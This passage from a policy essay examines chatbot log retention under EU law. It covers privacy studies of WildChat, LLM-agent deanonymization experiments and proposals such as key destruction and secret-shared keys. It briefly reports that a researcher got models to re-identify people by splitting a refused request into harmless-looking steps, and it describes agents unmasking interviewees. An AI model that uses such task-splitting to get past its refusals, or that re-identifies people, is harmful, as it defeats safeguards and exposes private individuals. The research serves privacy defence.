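If she complains on April 15 instead, the company has probably erased the chat, as the law allows. To preserve the evidence, she would have to find out about the chat within weeks, even though she took no part in it. In *Declaration of Jane Doe*, Doe (2026), who sued OpenAI over her ex-boyfriend's use of ChatGPT, told the court that she knew about many of his chats only because he sent them to her or copied her on his emails to OpenAI. Most people in her position would not learn about the chats this way.

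The GDPR also doesn't protect the dead, so if the man had killed his former partner, her family could not use her rights under Article 18 unless national law gave them something similar. Otherwise, they would have to rely on the company choosing to keep the chat or a court ordering it to. The pharmacy's customer would be much better off in Europe than either woman, because the chat is her own and she can demand a copy for as long as it exists.

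### Why the EU's top court rejected blanket retention

A law could solve the timing problem by making companies keep every chat for a year. The EU once tried something similar. A 2006 directive required telecom companies to store records of who contacted whom by phone or internet, when and from where, for six months to two years, so that police could use them. It did not cover what people said or wrote.

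In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the Court of Justice struck down the directive because it covered practically everyone in Europe, including people with no connection to any crime, and set no adequate limits on who could see the data or how companies had to secure them. The court did accept that fighting serious crime was a legitimate aim. But the judges thought such retention was likely to make people feel they were under constant surveillance. They also treated storing the data as an interference with privacy, whether or not anyone later looked at them.

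Sweden and Britain had similar national laws. In *Tele2 Sverige* (2016), the court held that EU law forbids "general and indiscriminate" retention of telecom data even to fight serious crime. Governments could still require retention of data about particular people, places or periods if they had objective grounds.

Later rulings added exceptions. *La Quadrature du Net* (2020) allows blanket retention for a limited time when a country faces a serious threat to its national security. To fight serious crime, it also allows governments to make companies store everyone's IP addresses for a limited time, and to order them to preserve data they still hold once a serious crime comes to light. In *SpaceNet* (2022), the court rejected a German blanket retention law even though it required retention for only four to ten weeks. In 2024 the court accepted broader use of IP addresses, even against online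 copyright infringement, on condition that companies store them strictly apart from other data so that nobody can piece together a person's private life.

### Does this case law reach chat logs?

The court has never ruled on a duty to keep chatbot conversations, but there is a strong argument that it would strike down a general one. Such a duty would cover hundreds of millions of people who had neither caused nor suffered any harm. It would also cover the content of their conversations, which is far more revealing than a list of phone calls. In 2014 the court stopped short of finding an even graver violation partly because the directive did not cover content. In *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights, a separate court, found that Russia had violated the right to private life by requiring messaging services to store all users' messages for six months and giving its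 security services access to them.

On the other side, most of the later telecom rulings rest on a directive that protects messages while a company carries them between other people. A chatbot company is arguably a party to the conversation, and it already keeps most chats until the user deletes them. The telecom laws also kept data for the police, whereas a duty to preserve evidence of AI harms could limit access to the user, an injured person or a court. European laws also require doctors and banks to keep intimate files for years.

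These differences weaken the analogy, but the objection remains. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects personal data no matter who holds them, and any law that requires retention must be proportionate. A doctor's duty to keep files is easy to defend because it concerns a professional relationship in which disputes are foreseeable. The same is true of a duty to log AI decisions on hiring or loans, or a pharmacy's advice on drugs. A duty to keep every conversation with a general chatbot has no link to likely disputes, and the Court of Justice would probably reject it.

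### What people tell chatbots

The strength of the privacy objection depends on what the chats contain. In *Trust No Bot*, Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) studied 5,000 English conversations from WildChat, the free research chatbot. They took one conversation per IP address, so that a few heavy users would not dominate, and scanned the conversations with a commercial Microsoft tool that detects details such as names, addresses and account numbers.

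The tool found such details in over 70% of the conversations, even though WildChat's creators had already used a simpler program to remove personal information. The details appeared in unexpected places, including 48% of translation requests and 16% of code-editing requests. In one case, the tool correctly flagged a passport number.

The 70% figure overstates how many users someone could identify. Most of the detections were names of people and organizations, which may be fictional when a user asks for a story. The tool also mistook pieces of computer code for web addresses. More worryingly, it missed sensitive information. When the researchers had GPT-4 look for sensitive subjects, it found sexual preferences, drug use and similar matters in almost 15% of conversations. The original tool detected nothing personal in one user's question about how much cannabis to put in a glass of milk.

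WildChat's users may not be typical, since some probably chose the service to hide their activity from OpenAI. But chats from ordinary accounts contain similar details. The National Law Review reports that researchers found full names, addresses and ID numbers in several chats from a batch of 1,000 leaked through ChatGPT's share links.

### Working out who wrote a text

Removing names protects people only if nobody can work out who they are from the remaining text. In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews in which its AI asked professionals how they use AI tools, after redacting names and other direct identifiers. Within weeks, Li used ordinary language models with web search to link six of 24 interviews with scientists to specific published works (*Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, 2026). The models refused some direct requests to identify people, but Li got around this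 by splitting the task into harmless-looking steps.

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) attacked the same dataset and identified nine of the 33 scientists who had discussed their past research. They also tested their method on 338 users of the forum Hacker News, whose identities they could check because the users had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. After the researchers removed the links, names and handles, an AI agent searched the web and correctly identified 226 of the users (67%), but named the wrong person 25 times. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

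People who link to their LinkedIn profiles aren't trying to hide, so 67% is too high for the average anonymous user. The scientists were also easy to identify, because a description of a research project leads to a paper that names its authors. Across all 1,250 interviews, most of them with people in other jobs, the rate was much lower. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) reports 43 matches supported by evidence, or 3.4%, and *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) reports 53. None of these teams had the true names to check against.

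To get around that problem, Wen and Li generated 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had taken public questions on Reddit. The best models identified about 48% of the people. Some models identified 15–28% without any web search, from what they had learned in training. The researchers then picked 143 transcripts that at least one model had solved and tried several ways of disguising them:

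| Change to the transcript | People identified, average of 12 model setups |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| Names of people, places and organizations masked by software | 62% |
| The same, then paraphrased | 46% |
| Revealing passages found by a trained model and removed | 35% |
| True details replaced with plausible false ones | 34% |

Researchers commonly mask names when they release chats, but this barely helped. At least one of the models still identified the person in 85% of the masked transcripts. The more effective changes add false details, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use the transcript as evidence of what happened. *A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found a similar trade-off with differential privacy, which adds random noise to hide any one person's contribution. The noise reduced the risk somewhat but made the text much less useful.

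Interviews are longer and more informative than most chats. The nearest test on real ChatGPT logs is small. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) started with 1,916 conversations from their own research group, selected 30 that touched on private matters, masked the names, email addresses and file paths, and gave all 30 to an AI agent with web search. The agent correctly named one person by combining clues about location, employer, research topic and the timing of events. At most 12 people had written the chats, so one person is a meaningful share of the group, but academics with public careers are again easy to find. The team also tested search histories that AOL, an internet company, released in 2006. They chose 40 that repeatedly referred to the same places, jobs and interests, and an agent identified ten of the people.

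A developer could also identify people by comparing anonymous chats with chats from known accounts. Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026), in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, sorted WildChat by date, treated the older conversations as a developer's identified records, and tried to match the newest quarter to them by similarity of meaning. They correctly linked at least one conversation for up to about 10% of WildChat users, and for 50–75% of a group of roughly 30 programmers who used coding assistants. Rewriting the prompts to hide names and writing style made little difference.

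Those rates come with a 10% false alarm rate among people who weren't in the older records. If 1,000 anonymous WildChat users have earlier chats on file and another 1,000 don't, the method would correctly link about 100 of the first group and wrongly match about 100 of the second. A match would therefore be a lead, but far from proof. Wrong matches can also do harm by attaching a stranger's confession to an innocent person.

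Together, the experiments suggest that a single short question about ibuprofen, without account details, would rarely identify anyone. The typical WildChat conversation in Pham and colleagues' data contains only 45 words from the user. A year of one person's chats is more likely to identify them, particularly if they have a public career.

### OpenAI's account of its own de-identification

OpenAI described the same weakness under oath before most of these studies appeared. When the newspapers called its processed chat logs anonymized, OpenAI (2025) replied that this was false. It cited two sworn declarations explaining that its de-identification removes direct identifiers but isn't designed to remove confidential source code, trading strategies, medical details or financial information. In a later filing, OpenAI (2025) pointed to AOL's release of supposedly anonymous search logs, from which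 reporters at The New York Times itself had identified one woman.

OpenAI had an interest in making its de-identification sound weak, because it was trying to avoid handing over 20 million chats, but the experiments support its description. They also make it harder to defend OpenAI's policy that lets it keep de-identified copies of chats after users delete them. If removing names leaves medical details in place, as the company told the court, a user's description of an illness may remain in OpenAI's copy after the user deletes the chat.

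According to Mondaq's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*, the judges relied on three safeguards: the smaller sample, de-identification and the protective order. The studies weaken the case for relying on de-identification. The protective order probably protects users most, since it forbids the people who hold the chats from trying to identify anyone, but it works only if they obey it and keep their computers secure. If someone could trace only one chat in 1,000, a leak of the sample would expose 20,000 chats.

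OpenAI had proposed to search the sample for the newspapers' text and produce only the matches. The newspapers estimated that 0.001% to 0.006% of the chats were relevant, or 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million. For the rest, the parties would have used automatic labels showing what kind of task each chat involved. This would have protected nearly every user. But the newspapers would have had to rely on searches run by their opponent, though a neutral expert could have run them instead.

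### Codes, hashes and destroyed keys

An outside auditor who receives chats with codes in place of names may not hold personal data. The Court of Justice considered a similar question in *EDPS v SRB* in September 2025. An EU agency, the Single Resolution Board, had collected comments from the shareholders and creditors of a failed Spanish bank. datenschutz notizen's *Pseudonymised data not always personal according to the latest CJEU judgement* explains that the board replaced the names with random codes that only it could link back. The board then passed some of the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte.

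According to Jones Day's *CJEU Clarifies Scope of Personal Data in EDPS v SRB Decision* (2025), the CJEU held that a personal opinion necessarily relates to the person who holds it, and that coded data are personal data for a recipient only if the recipient can reasonably identify the people concerned. The case arose under a law for EU institutions, but that law defines personal data in the same words as the GDPR, so the ruling matters for companies too, as Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* points out.

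A developer that keeps the list of codes therefore still holds personal data. Its auditor might not, but the GDPR's test takes account of the cost, time and technology available, and an AI agent can now attempt an identification for a few dollars. A long chat full of biographical detail is probably personal data in the auditor's hands, while a single question about painkillers probably isn't. Sorting millions of chats into those two groups would require reading them, so a careful auditor would treat them all as personal data.

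In guidelines on blockchains published for consultation in April 2025, the EDPB said that a hash of personal data is generally still personal data. The board was more favorable to salted hashes and commitments if the original text and the secret salt are stored separately, where the company can delete them. Without the salt, nobody can check a guess at the original text against the remaining hash or commitment.

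This mostly suits the receipts and signed logs that cryptographers have proposed. But even if nobody can recover a word of a deleted chat, the entry that VCT leaves in the user's account record shows that this person deleted something at that moment, which is itself personal data. The GDPR also requires a company to be able to show that it obeyed the law, including by carrying out deletions, so the company could reasonably defend keeping the entry for a while, though keeping it forever would be harder to justify.

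A company can also delete a chat without finding every copy, by encrypting each chat with a separate key from the start and destroying that key when the user asks for erasure. Every backup then becomes unreadable at once. The GDPR does not mention this method, and encrypted data remain personal data as long as anyone can get the key. Destroying every copy of the key comes very close to erasure, though someone might break the encryption decades later, and the user has to trust that the company kept no spare. Anyone who needs the chat as evidence loses it, just as if the file had been deleted.

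### Keeping less and still having evidence

A company could delete chats after a short period by default and keep them longer only when something goes wrong. This resembles the freezing orders that the Court of Justice allows for telecom data, and most people's chats would still be deleted on schedule. The weakness is that a problem may come to light only after the chats are gone, and this doesn't just affect people like the pharmacy's customer. Eight months passed between OpenAI's ban on the Tumbler Ridge shooter's first account and the attack.

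The trigger should therefore include the company's own warnings, such as a ban or a serious safety flag, as well as complaints. That would have preserved the shooter's chats, but not the pharmacy customer's, since nobody noticed anything wrong with the ibuprofen answer. It would also preserve innocent people's chats. If safety systems flagged one in 1,000 of 3 billion daily exchanges, the company would preserve 3 million a day, many of them from people in distress. These holds need an expiry date and human review.

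Random samples are useful for estimating how common a problem is. Suppose a company randomly selects one chat in 1,000, before users can delete anything, and keeps it for two years. Out of a billion chats, it keeps a million. If one chat in 10,000 contains dangerous advice, the sample should include about 100 such chats, enough to estimate the rate to within about 20%. The company can delete the other 999 million. But the sample has only a 0.1% chance of containing a particular victim's chat, so it is nearly useless for her lawsuit. Users can also ask the company to erase their chats from the sample. The GDPR lets a company refuse if erasure would seriously impair statistical research, but that would be hard to show for one chat in a million.

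Another approach keeps the text but makes it hard for anyone to read alone. The company encrypts each stored chat and splits the key into three shares, any two of which are enough to rebuild it. A toy version uses the numbers 0 to 10, and starts again from 0 after 10. If the key is 7, the software picks a random step, say 5, and computes

$$7 + 5x \quad \text{for } x = 1, 2, 3$$

This gives 12, 17 and 22, which become 1, 6 and 0. Someone with the first two shares can see that the step is 5 and subtract it from 1 to get the key, $-4$, which is 7 in this arithmetic. Someone with only one share learns nothing about the key, because some step would produce that share for every possible key.

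The user could hold one share, the company another, and an independent body, such as a court office, the third. In ordinary use, the user and the company can open the chat together. If the user is dead or refuses, the company and the independent body can open it under a court order. A hacker who breaks into only one of the three cannot read the chat. To erase the chat, at least two of the three must destroy their shares.

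The arrangement can't stop the company from secretly keeping an unencrypted copy, because its model has to read the text to answer. It also needs an institution that does not yet exist and that governments would be tempted to pressure. It makes most sense for records that there is a clear reason to keep, such as chats on hold after a complaint, and much less sense as a justification for keeping everything.

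### Breaches, subpoenas and self-censorship

A store of conversations is a danger even if its owner means well. In 2020 a blackmailer who had stolen records from Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy company, began threatening to publish patients' therapy notes unless they paid. In January 2025 the security firm Wiz found that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had left a database of more than a million log entries, some containing users' chats, open on the internet. Keeping chats longer increases what an intruder gets, though it doesn't make a break-in more likely on any given day. If traffic is steady, a company that keeps chats for a year holds about 12 times as many as one that keeps them for 30 days.

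Lawful access grows in the same way. Coyer and Soni, in *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, point out that users may want a chatbot to remember past conversations, and that what it remembers can end up in a lawsuit. A store of chats created by law for people harmed by AI would also be open to divorce lawyers, immigration officers and the police, unless the law barred them. A later government could remove that bar, which would expose the chats already stored.

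People may also stop asking sensitive questions if records of their conversations are kept. In 2008, after Germany began to require telecom companies to keep call records, opponents of the law commissioned a survey of about 1,000 people. Around half said they would probably avoid contacting a drug counselor, psychotherapist or marriage counselor by phone or email if they needed one. The sponsors wanted that result, and people's predictions about themselves are unreliable. WildChat can't be used to check whether people hold back, because anyone put off by the prospect of publication isn't in the dataset.
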